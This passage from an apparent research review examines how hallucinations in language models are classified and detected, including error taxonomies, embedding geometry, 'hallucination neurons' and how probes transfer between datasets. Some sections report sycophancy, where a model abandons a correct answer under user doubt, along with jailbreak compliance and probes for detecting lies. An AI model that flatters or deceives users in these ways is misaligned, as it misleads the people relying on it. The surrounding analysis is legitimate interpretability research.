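The definitions of the two error types also partly determine the results for answer probability. When the name is blocked, a model can only give a generic answer to "The name of the father of … is", and its probability must be spread over many names. Blocking changes little in an unassociated error, by definition, so the probability must already have been spread out before the blocking. Detectors that look for low confidence or varying answers should therefore catch most of these errors. Associated errors depend on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does, so they are hard to distinguish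 from correct answers by confidence or variation.

The link with popularity doesn't follow from the definition, because page views don't depend on a model's attention. The link also fits a 2024 result from Jiang, Qi and colleagues. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* covers only facts that a model could state under some other wording. Among those facts, popularity had no significant relation to whether the model named a wrong entity, expressed uncertainty or said something irrelevant. Popularity may therefore matter mainly because models know little about obscure people.

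The refusal results are also largely independent of the labelling, since the definition doesn't involve how training on one question affects another. But the model that learned to refuse questions with unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, and 28% of those with associated errors. It may have learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar names. That would be a real property of the model, but the two error types would then be a by-product of how familiar the subject is.

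### Two clusters or a gradient

Both schemes split a continuous quantity at a chosen point. Yu and colleagues split a rank at 1%, and Cheang and colleagues split a shift at an average. Any such split produces two groups with different averages, even when there is only one kind of thing. If we split adults at the average height, the taller group would weigh more and wear larger shoes, but this wouldn't show that there are two kinds of adult.

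The average shift among correct answers is an especially awkward cut-off. Suppose five correct answers have shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so that the cut-off is 0.3. An error with a shift of 0.29 then counts as unassociated, although two of the five correct answers depend on their subjects even less. A lower cut-off would reclassify many errors as associated, so the finding that 84% of LLaMA-3's errors are unassociated depends heavily on the choice of cut-off.

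Cheang and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items lie closer to their own group than to the other. For LLaMA-3, it was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, and almost exactly zero between associated errors and correct answers. Unassociated errors therefore look unlike correct answers, while associated errors don't. This doesn't establish whether the errors themselves form two clusters, because a continuous spread of errors, cut in the middle, could give the same result.

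*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) has the same problem in another form. The researchers blocked attention from the key words of a question and sorted answers by whether this changed a probe's classification of them as true or false. They report a sharp divergence between the two groups. But if the probe's cut-off is 0.5, a fall in its score from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change and a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't. Blocking randomly chosen words had a negligible effect, which is good evidence that the key words matter, but not that the model uses them in exactly two ways.

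A simple test would be to sort the errors into ten bands by the size of the shift, without naming any types, and report the AUROC and the refusal rate for each band. A steady change from band to band would mean a gradient, and a sudden jump would support two types. Cheang and colleagues already have the data for this.

### Whether the two schemes agree

It would be natural to assume that extraction failures are associated errors and enrichment failures are unassociated ones. The definitions don't require this, as the Obama example shows:

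| | Answer depends on Obama (associated) | Answer hardly depends on Obama (unassociated) |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu reaches the top 1% (extraction) | Honolulu and Chicago both surface, and the model answers Chicago | Honolulu surfaces, but little of it reaches the last token, and the model answers Tokyo |
| Honolulu never reaches the top 1% (enrichment) | The model links Obama with Chicago but not with Honolulu | The model retrieves little about Obama and answers Tokyo |

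Cases in the lower left cell are probably common. A model can be trained on a lot of text about a person without learning the fact it is asked for, and its wrong answer will still depend on the person's name.

Nobody appears to have applied both rules to the same errors. Extraction failures made up 78% of Llama-2's errors and associated hallucinations 16% of LLaMA-3's, but the models and questions differed too much to compare these figures. A researcher could settle this by computing both quantities for each of a single model's errors and checking whether they are correlated.

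Neither scheme matches the behavioural split between missing and unused knowledge either. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama-2 for the same facts in different words. It answered "mathematics" when a sentence about the scholar Isaac Barrow's field began "The expertise of", but replied that his field was unclear when they asked for it in a question. They also applied the logit lens to the last token. Averaged over types of fact, the right answer ranked first at the most favourable layer in 78% of cases when the model went on to give it, but in only 31% when it answered wrongly.

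In most of these errors on known facts, therefore, the correct answer seems never to have become prominent inside the model, while in a minority it seems to have become prominent and then been replaced by another. The label "unused knowledge" would cover both cases. Jiang and colleagues looked at the last token and Yu and colleagues at the subject, so an answer that doesn't appear at the last token may still have been available at the subject.

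### Predicting a type from hidden states

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the researchers worked in the opposite direction. They defined error types by behaviour and then asked whether a probe could predict the type from the model's hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used these rules, among others:

| Type | Rule for the 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|---|
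| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | Right and wrong answers each appear at least 5 times, at rates no more than 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The second type counts as an error type because a model that usually answers correctly can still give a wrong answer. The types overlap on purpose. A model that gives one wrong answer 15 times and 15 other answers once each fits both the "consistently incorrect" and "many answers" types. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each type, so they didn't need a tie-break.

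The high figure for "many answers" is not very surprising. A model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so those states have to reflect whether one answer dominates or the probability is spread across many. The probe shows that this information is also easy to read.

Here too, the types come from dividing continuous quantities into categories. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half of the time, a sample of 30 answers has a 57% chance of containing it at least 15 times. A second sample would change the label about half the time. This noise may explain some of the weak results for consistently incorrect answers.

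On a test of gender bias called Winobias, consistently incorrect answers were much easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, almost the same as for consistently correct answers. With few possible answers, being consistently wrong is nearly the opposite of being consistently right, so a probe for correctness would do well on both.

The same experiments also cast doubt on the broader conclusion of Cheang and colleagues that hidden states reflect how a model recalls knowledge and contain no information about truth. Their best probe reached 0.69 on associated errors, poor but clearly better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues also seem to have read the hidden state at the end of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, moving a probe for the same base model from the end of the question to the answer raised AUROC on trivia from 0.73 to 0.82.

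In another experiment, the researchers had a probe choose among the 30 sampled answers. On questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the probe chose the right answer 27% to 53% of the time, depending on the model, while a random choice was right 15% to 22% of the time. The model's internal state can therefore contain some information that distinguishes a consistent wrong answer from the right one, even when nothing in the model's behaviour favours the right one.

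Errors seem to differ in how much they draw on what a model has learned about the subject, and the link with page views is the best evidence that this difference isn't just a product of the labelling. The difference is more likely to be one of degree than a division into two types, since popularity and familiarity also vary by degree. The case for separate enrichment and extraction failures is weaker. It rests on a lenient cut-off, a patching experiment in which the wrong answer usually stayed ahead of the right one, and a repair that treated both failures at once.

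## Types predicted from the geometry of embeddings

Yu et al. and Cheang et al. started with wrong answers and looked for ways to divide them. Researchers can also derive the types from a theory and then check whether errors fit, which makes it easier to find out that the theory is wrong. In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) derived three types from static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before it uses any context. Tokens with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

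Korun used k-means to sort the whole-word tokens of 11 older models into 40 clusters per model, and proposed three ways a model could go wrong. If the context is weak, the model drifts towards the centre of the embedding space, where common and generic words lie. If the context is misleading, the model commits to the wrong cluster. If the prompt calls for a combination of ideas absent from training, the model lands in a region with no cluster nearby.

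The predictions rely mainly on three measures. Two of them use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

- **Cluster membership** is a vector's average cosine similarity to the five nearest cluster centres.
- **Peak similarity** is its cosine similarity to the nearest centre alone.
- **Norm** is its length.

If a vector's five highest similarities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its membership is 0.4 and its peak similarity is 0.6. Doubling the vector's length would change only its norm.

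| Type | Predicted measurements | Prompts meant to induce it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to the centre | Low membership, low norm | "The"; "It is" |
| Wrong cluster | High membership, high peak similarity | "The bank announced record levels of"; "She picked up the bat and" |
| Coverage gap | Low peak similarity | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

The evidence that the clusters exist is weaker than it looks. In all 11 models, tokens were more similar to their own cluster's centre (0.50 on average) than to the other centres (0.29), and Korun concludes that the clusters are real. But k-means assigns each token to the nearest centre, so such a difference would appear even in data without clusters, just as splitting adults by height produces two groups with different average heights. A comparison with random vectors would show whether the difference is larger in real embeddings.

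### The test in GPT-2-small

Korun (2026) tested the types in *From Prerequisites to Predictions* by writing 15 prompts for each and having GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, continue every prompt for 60 tokens. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds, and measured both the static embeddings of the generated tokens and the last-layer hidden states that produced them. Korun predicted that only the hidden states would reveal the type.

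The results partly reversed this prediction. In the static embeddings, tokens from the coverage-gap prompts had an average norm of 3.22, compared with 3.11 for each of the other types, and the difference was significant in most runs. Rarer words have longer vectors in GPT-2, so this mainly shows that unusual prompts led the model to produce unusual words. Korun later summarized the experiment as showing that static embeddings do not encode the type (p = 0.47, so chance alone would often produce differences this large). That fits the results for cluster membership but not those for norm.

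In the hidden states, the coverage-gap prompts had the lowest norm in 19 of 20 runs, averaging 237.3, but the difference was rarely significant. Korun treats this as support for the coverage-gap type. But the theory predicted a low norm for drift, and the drift prompts had the highest, at 245.8. Low peak similarity, the predicted sign of a coverage gap, did not appear reliably in either space. No measure separated the drift prompts from the wrong-cluster prompts.

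Korun also used thresholds to define a zone for each type. In the hidden states, 7.3% of the tokens from drift prompts fell in the drift zone, a smaller share than from wrong-cluster prompts (8.0%) or coverage-gap prompts (9.2%).

These failures may reflect the prompts more than the types, because nobody checked whether the continuations were hallucinations. No reading of an ambiguous prompt is wrong, and GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is sensible. It continued "It is" with a remark about financial flows from "Thai crocodile feed", which is not generic. The coverage-gap prompts contain rare or invented words, and Korun acknowledges that these words could explain the difference in norm.

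Hidden states can also vary with the kind of prompt without varying with the kind of error. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), the prompts' hidden states formed groups at the first step. One group of 23 prompts, which invited invention or misled the model, had an average hallucination rate of 0.83, compared with 0.07 for a group of six factual prompts. A fairer test of Korun's types would compare right and wrong continuations of the same prompts.

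### Whitening

GPT-2's hidden states all point in nearly the same direction, with a peak similarity of about 0.993 whatever the prompt. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, therefore rescaled the space. Whitening finds the directions along which hidden states vary most and gives each the same spread. The new coordinate of a hidden state h along direction i is

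w_i = (h − μ) · v_i / √(λ_i + ε),

where μ is the average hidden state, v_i is the direction, λ_i is the variance along it and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose hidden states typically vary by 100 units along one direction and by 1 unit along another. After whitening, a difference of 10 units along the first counts as 0.1, while a difference of 2 units along the second counts as 2. Small but consistent differences become easier to see, and so does noise.

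Korun doubled the number of prompts to 30 per type and kept the 256 directions with the most variance. The average peak similarity was now 0.180 for wrong-cluster prompts, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs each pair of types differed significantly, after a correction for testing several pairs:

| Measure | Drift and wrong cluster | Drift and coverage gap | Wrong cluster and coverage gap |
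|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, static embeddings, 15 prompts | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Norm, hidden states, 15 prompts | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Peak similarity, whitened hidden states, 30 prompts | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Whitening thus helped separate wrong-cluster prompts from coverage-gap prompts, but it didn't help with the original puzzle, which was separating drift from wrong-cluster prompts. Korun calls the result for that pair a hint and recommends treating the two types as unresolved. Even the separation between wrong-cluster and coverage-gap prompts is modest, with a median effect size equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66.

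### Whether the result was predicted

Part of the ordering was predicted in advance. The first paper predicted that peak similarity would be high for wrong-cluster errors and low for coverage gaps, and the second named whitening as a possible next step. But the predictions for the second experiment gave no value for drift on this measure, so the full ordering, with drift in the middle, was added later.

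Korun also chose the measure after seeing results. The whitening paper was originally built around cluster entropy, which measures how evenly a vector's similarity is spread across the clusters. After correction for multiple tests, entropy separated drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts per type, but in just one with 30. Korun then switched to peak similarity, calling it the "theoretically correct" measure. The correction covered the pairs of types compared within each measure but not the choice between measures.

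Entropy was a confusing measure for this theory. The paper reuses the symbol for cluster membership to denote entropy, and still predicts a high value for wrong-cluster errors. But entropy should be low when a model commits to one cluster, because the similarity is then concentrated there.

Korun reports in detail how the entropy result turned out to be false, even though it had pointed in the same direction in all 20 runs. He defends the peak-similarity result partly by noting that it was just as consistent. Since every run reuses the same prompts, this consistency rules out luck in the sampling of tokens but not in the choice of prompts, so new prompts would be a better test than more runs.

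"Commitment" may also be too strong a word for a peak similarity of 0.180. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. In n dimensions, their cosine similarity typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for n = 256. The highest of 40 such similarities would average roughly 0.13, not far below the values Korun observed. The paper, which criticises other researchers' use of whitening, also found that nonsense categories (one put a toaster with a penguin) and untrained weights produced much the same patterns after whitening as real concepts. This makes the differences between Korun's prompts harder to interpret, although it doesn't explain them, because all the prompts went through the same transformation.

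### What one small model can show

Korun proposed that drift and wrong-cluster prompts looked alike either because GPT-2-small was too small to represent the difference or because the difference was confined to a few directions and averaging hid it. When a search through six bands of directions found no difference, Korun concluded that the model lacked capacity. But the search would also have found none if the two types weren't distinct, or if the prompts hadn't induced them. If capacity is the explanation, the difference between the types should grow in larger models, but Korun has not tested any.

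Results from a model as small as GPT-2-small may not carry over to larger ones, because the mix of errors changes with size. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) covers 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest of which is more than six times as large as GPT-2-small. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the right answer still had substantial probability when the model committed to a wrong one, and this share rose with size. The paper doesn't test Korun's types, but it gives a reason to expect that, if they exist, their proportions are different in current models.

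### The position of a response

A second geometric taxonomy starts from the finished text. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, used a separate embedding model to turn each question, supporting document and response into a single vector. The taxonomy first appeared in February 2026, and Marín revised it in March. Its three types are:

- **Unfaithfulness:** the response ignores a document that the user supplied.
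- **Confabulation:** the response invents something foreign to the subject, for example that FDIC, the name of the US deposit insurer, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". This is yet another sense of the word.
- **Factual error:** the response gets a detail wrong within the right subject, for example that the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000, when the limit is $250,000.

For unfaithfulness, Marín compares two angles. With θ for the angle between two vectors, r for the response, q for the question and c for the document,

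SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c).

A response 60 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the document scores 1.2, which suggests that it used the document. If the angle from the question were 45 degrees instead, the response would score 0.9, which would suggest that it stayed close to the question.

For invented content, the score depends on the direction from question to response. Marín averages this direction over a set of correct answers and measures how closely a new response follows it, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the AUROC figures from the February and March versions:

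| Type | Test errors | Writer of the errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | HaluEval questions | Model told to fabricate | 0.78–0.82 |
| Invented content | 142 examples made for the paper | Human | 0.96 |
| Invented content | HaluEval questions / dialogues | Model told to fabricate | 0.99 / 0.68 |
| Invented content | ExpertQA / FELM / WikiBio | Models answering normally | 0.70 / 0.65 / 0.58 |
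| Factual error | TruthfulQA | Human | 0.54 |

The direction learned from HaluEval's questions worked poorly on its dialogues (0.61), and the direction learned from the dialogues did worse than guessing on the questions (0.38). For the human-written examples, changing the subject between finance, medicine and law reduced performance by only 3.8%. Marín infers that machine-made benchmarks capture how a model writes when told to lie. That is plausible, but the human-written examples may also share a style across subjects, because they were written for one paper to illustrate one type. The lower figures for errors that models made while answering normally are probably a better guide to practical use.

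Marín also treats the same false answers to HaluEval questions as unfaithful when testing the first score and as invented when testing the second. The second score detects them better, which shows that the scores work differently, but not that they detect different types of error.

Marín seems to have based the labels for the other datasets on the results, attributing the poor figure for WikiBio to factual errors mixed in with inventions, and the better one for ExpertQA to content that departs from the subject. Neither dataset has independent type labels for its errors, so this explanation can't be checked.

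Factual errors are the type that this geometry cannot detect. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, the score barely beat guessing (0.535, p = 0.265). A classifier trained on the full vectors reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged. A sensible explanation for the failure is that embeddings reflect which words occur in similar contexts, so "Lyon is the capital of France" lies close to the same sentence about Paris. This limit applies to vectors of the finished text, and probes on a model's hidden states can do better.

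Marín suggests that supplying a document with the right answer makes a factual error detectable, because the error then counts as unfaithfulness. The sentence about $500,000 would then change type even though its words and their cause stayed the same, much as an extrinsic hallucination can become an intrinsic one. The first score would also probably miss the error. If a wrong figure hardly moves a sentence away from the correct version, the sentence will lie close to the document too.

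Korun's types remain hypotheses, and the one with the most support, the coverage gap, may reflect rare words more than missing knowledge. Marín distinguishes inventions that go off topic from wrong details that stay on topic, which helps predict what an embedding-based detector will miss. This distinction can't show that the two kinds of error have different causes, because the vectors come from a model that didn't produce the errors.

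## Neurons said to drive several kinds of error

Korun and Marín looked for features that distinguish types of error, while other researchers have looked for a cause shared by errors with different names. If one small part of a model made it invent facts, accept false premises and give in to user pressure, a taxonomy that treats these as unrelated types would only be sorting the situations in which one fault appears. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports finding such a part in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Later experiments support some of its claims better than others.

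### Finding the neurons

A neuron in one of a model's MLPs computes a single number for each token, its activation. It multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the MLP's output. Gao and colleagues scored a neuron's contribution as the length of what it adds, divided by the length of the whole output:

contribution = |z| · ‖w‖ / ‖h‖,

where z is the activation, w is the neuron's output vector and h is the MLP's total output for that token. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the total output has length 50, its contribution is 0.02.

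They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 cases in which the model was right all ten times and 1,000 in which it was wrong all ten times without ever declining. They then averaged each neuron's contribution over the words that state the answer and, separately, over the remaining words. A classifier had to pick out the answer words of wrong answers from everything else. Training it meant minimising

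classification loss + λ Σ |θ_j|,

where θ_j is the weight on neuron j. Every weight other than zero adds to the penalty, so the classifier keeps a neuron only if it helps enough. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that end up with positive weights H-neurons, for "hallucination-associated". In Gemma-3-4B they are about 0.01% of all neurons, or roughly 35 out of 348,160, and in no model are they more than 0.035%.

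The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test questions | H-neurons | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Web questions (NQ-Open) | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Nonexistent things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The last row is the least convincing. For one model, a classifier using random neurons scored 81% on questions about nonexistent things. A good reply to such a question presumably declines to answer, so the classifier may only be separating refusals from answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier using H-neurons did worse than guessing.

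The selection method also limits what we can conclude from the neurons. Gao and colleagues chose them using only errors that recurred ten times out of ten, the type that Simhi and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably also about more obscure subjects than questions it always gets right, so the neurons may partly reflect how obscure the subject is. The same classifiers also worked on the base models, so whatever the neurons detect was present before any training to follow instructions.

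### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and running four benchmarks. They describe all four as tests of over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

| Benchmark | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question with a false premise, for example about a cat's feathers |
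| FaithEval | Following a passage that contradicts well-known facts |
| Sycophancy | Changing a right answer to a wrong one after the user expresses doubt |
| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information, for example about weapons |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. For example, sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B first increased and then fell.

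Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general disposition to comply. They see factual hallucination as one result, in which a model that doesn't know the answer gives one anyway because the user expects it. If they are right, errors with different names share a cause and might share a remedy. The names could still be useful, since a shared cause can have different triggers. For example, alcohol makes drivers more likely both to speed and to miss a stop sign, but a speed limiter prevents only the speeding.

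However, the four behaviours are not all errors. A harmful instruction can be accurate. Ji and colleagues would call following a false passage faithful and contradicting it an intrinsic hallucination. FaithEval also scores following the passage as correct. By that standard, turning up the neurons increases one type of error and reduces another. In all four behaviours, the model does as the prompt suggests, whether or not the result is false.

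None of the four benchmarks measures ordinary wrong answers to factual questions, although Gao and colleagues used such answers to select the neurons. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons in the scaling experiment. Two later papers include both checks.

### Six domains and six tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained a separate classifier for each of six domains and tested every classifier on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others.

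| Domain | Task | AUROC, same domain | AUROC, average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose the holding of a court case | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Answer a multiple-choice school question | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judge whether conduct is acceptable | 0.846 | 0.575 |
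| Code | Say whether a program has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The classifiers barely worked for code, but the gap remains when code is excluded, with averages of 0.823 and 0.590. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination is a family of processes that differ by domain, not a single mechanism.

The conclusion may be right, but the domains differ in task as well as subject, and only the first task resembles the one Gao and colleagues used. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including labeling a neutral sentence about a company "positive". There is little reason to expect that mistake to share a cause with an invented fact. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but both are also multiple-choice tasks, which is a simpler explanation.

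Some classifiers did much worse than guessing in a new domain. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in the other. But a classifier could produce this pattern without detecting errors. Suppose it has only learned to recognise when the model answers "yes", and that on 100 questions about code the model answers "yes" 50 times, 30 of them wrongly, and "no" 50 times, 10 of them wrongly. The classifier then gets an AUROC of 0.71. If the error rates for "yes" and "no" are swapped on moral questions, the same classifier gets 0.29.

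The selected neurons also depend on the prompt. When Vaddi and Vaddi told one model to think step by step about the same trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55. Some of their tests are small, with as few as 26 answers. They also didn't divide a neuron's contribution by the MLP's total output, so their study isn't an exact replication.

Their scaling experiment tests more directly whether the neurons cause errors. In three models, silencing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it. This weakens the claim that a disposition to comply produces ordinary factual errors, though it doesn't contradict the results on compliance,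 since the two papers measured different behaviour.

### Different neurons, similar information

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original experiment, repeating the search on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked, with AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 from sets of only two to nine neurons. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them, so some of these classifiers may partly detect refusals.

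The selected neurons were much less stable. If two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty leads the classifier to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on small differences in the data. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier hadn't selected. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the sets of selected neurons had average Jaccard scores of only 0.45 to 0.69. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among the top-ranked.

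No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The classifiers nevertheless worked on one another's data:

| Pair of datasets | Neurons in common | AUROC, first to second | AUROC, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0.646 | 0.809 |

Four shared neurons are far more than chance would produce, since random sets of this size would share about 0.0002 on average. In the last row, which is the most informative, the NQ-Open classifier worked better on BioASQ than on its own dataset, where it reached 0.702, although the two sets of neurons did not overlap. Different neurons can evidently carry much the same information, so finding no shared neurons is not evidence of separate causes.

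Cavus and colleagues also silenced the neurons. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they silenced random neurons from the same layers. The medical model's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, compared with 50.4% when they silenced random neurons. Both drops were statistically significant, and they take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect as a group.

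Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy, which fits poorly with the original theory, because removing a cause of hallucination should not make a model less accurate. A less compliant model may decline more often and so lose some right answers along with the wrong ones, but accuracy alone can't confirm this. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models. That looks more like general disturbance, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out.

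### One direction for each dataset

Detectors that use whole hidden states also perform poorly on new data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. With Llama-2 7B, overall AUROC on SQuAD was between 0.48 and 0.55.

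Even the good results on RAGTruth partly depended on the type of task. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts that Llama-2 7B wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that flags every text written from structured data, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, reached 0.73 to 0.75. If a detector has mostly learned to recognise the task, its failure on another dataset is weak evidence about the causes of errors.

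A later result seems at first to support a single mechanism. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models prewritten true and false responses from three datasets, and calculated the difference between the average hidden states:

δ = μ_false − μ_true.

A response's position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.952 for a probe that used the whole hidden state. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction, detection fell to 0.499. That drop was almost mathematically certain, because once any two groups have the same average, a linear probe has almost nothing left to separate them by.

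A single direction also doesn't imply a single cause. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of error, one that shifts the hidden state by 2 units along one axis and another that shifts it by 2 units along a second axis. The average shift across all the errors is 1 unit along each axis, which is a single direction.

The direction also changed with the dataset. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA split by question category. Lee and colleagues infer that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a writing style and labelling rules, so their directions should be similar whether or not they share a type of error.

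Another experiment in the same paper counts against the inference. Lee and colleagues kept the TruthfulQA questions and changed only the source of the answers, having a model write its own. The direction learned from prewritten answers then had an AUROC of 0.477, and its cosine similarity to the direction for the model's own answers was −0.095.

### Reading a transfer result

A detector trained on one type of error learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, including their format and style, so it can fail on a second type even if both have the same cause. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful case because it compares errors within the same references. The researchers trained separate probes to detect wrong authors, titles, venues, years and identifiers in citations generated by Qwen2.5-32B. The probes' AUROC was 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they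 were trained on and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

A change of dataset can't explain this drop, but each probe used only the tokens of its own field, so a probe trained on names was tested on digits. Failed transfer doesn't prove that the errors have separate causes, because when a model makes up an entire paper, the author names, title and identifier are all wrong for the same reason. Suppressing the neurons that Chen and colleagues had selected for the fields improved accuracy across fields, though more in some than in others, while suppressing random neurons didn't. This suggests more overlap between fields than the probe results do.

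Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show that a probe can miss a direction that exists. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with AUROC around 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on the combined data worked on every type, including sycophantic lying.

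Even if a probe trained on several kinds of error detects them all, that doesn't prove they share a cause either. In the example with two axes, a probe pointing halfway between the axes would detect both kinds of error, even though a probe trained on one kind would be useless for the other. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one sort of statement, and these were better for steering the model towards correct answers. Steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse, so the model may not use it to produce its answers.

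Low cosine similarity between directions is weak evidence too, because it gives equal weight to directions in which hidden states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used a version that corrects for this:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, but the corrected figure is 0.83, because both probes rank most examples by the first axis. In the experiments, the corrected version explained 98% of the variation in transfer and the ordinary one 56%.

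How well a detector transfers can also depend on the model, even when the questions are the same. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on English questions and tested them on Arabic translations. For Phi-4-mini, AUROC was 0.780, about the same as after training on Arabic (0.776). For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, it was 0.433, compared with 0.789 after training on Arabic. This difference is a weak reason to conclude that errors in the two languages have one cause in Phi-4-mini and two in Silma.

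Detectors sometimes did better on a dataset when they were trained on a different one. On an Arabic benchmark called HalluScore, the AUROC for Phi-4-mini rose from 0.570 to 0.718 when the training data came from another Arabic dataset. But the published scores imply that only 9 of the 206 test answers were not hallucinations, so this gain may be due to chance.

Good transfer can be equally misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly detected lies about the other two. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the prompts, which shared a template, rather than anything specific to deception.

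The probe in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses the hidden states of a separate model that reads the finished response, not those of the model that wrote it. On RAGTruth, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 for responses by six different models, and leaving one of the six out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. The separate model's hidden states can reflect only what is visible in the text, so these results show that unsupported responses by different models look alike, not that the models produce them in the same way.

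Rathmayr and colleagues caution that the training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so a high score can't show whether the probe tracks unsupported content or the convention. This caveat applies to most of these detectors. On HaluEval, another dataset, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for answers to questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, although the training data included summaries. An annotator convention can therefore look like a real distinction inside a model if researchers test the probe only on labels that follow the same convention.

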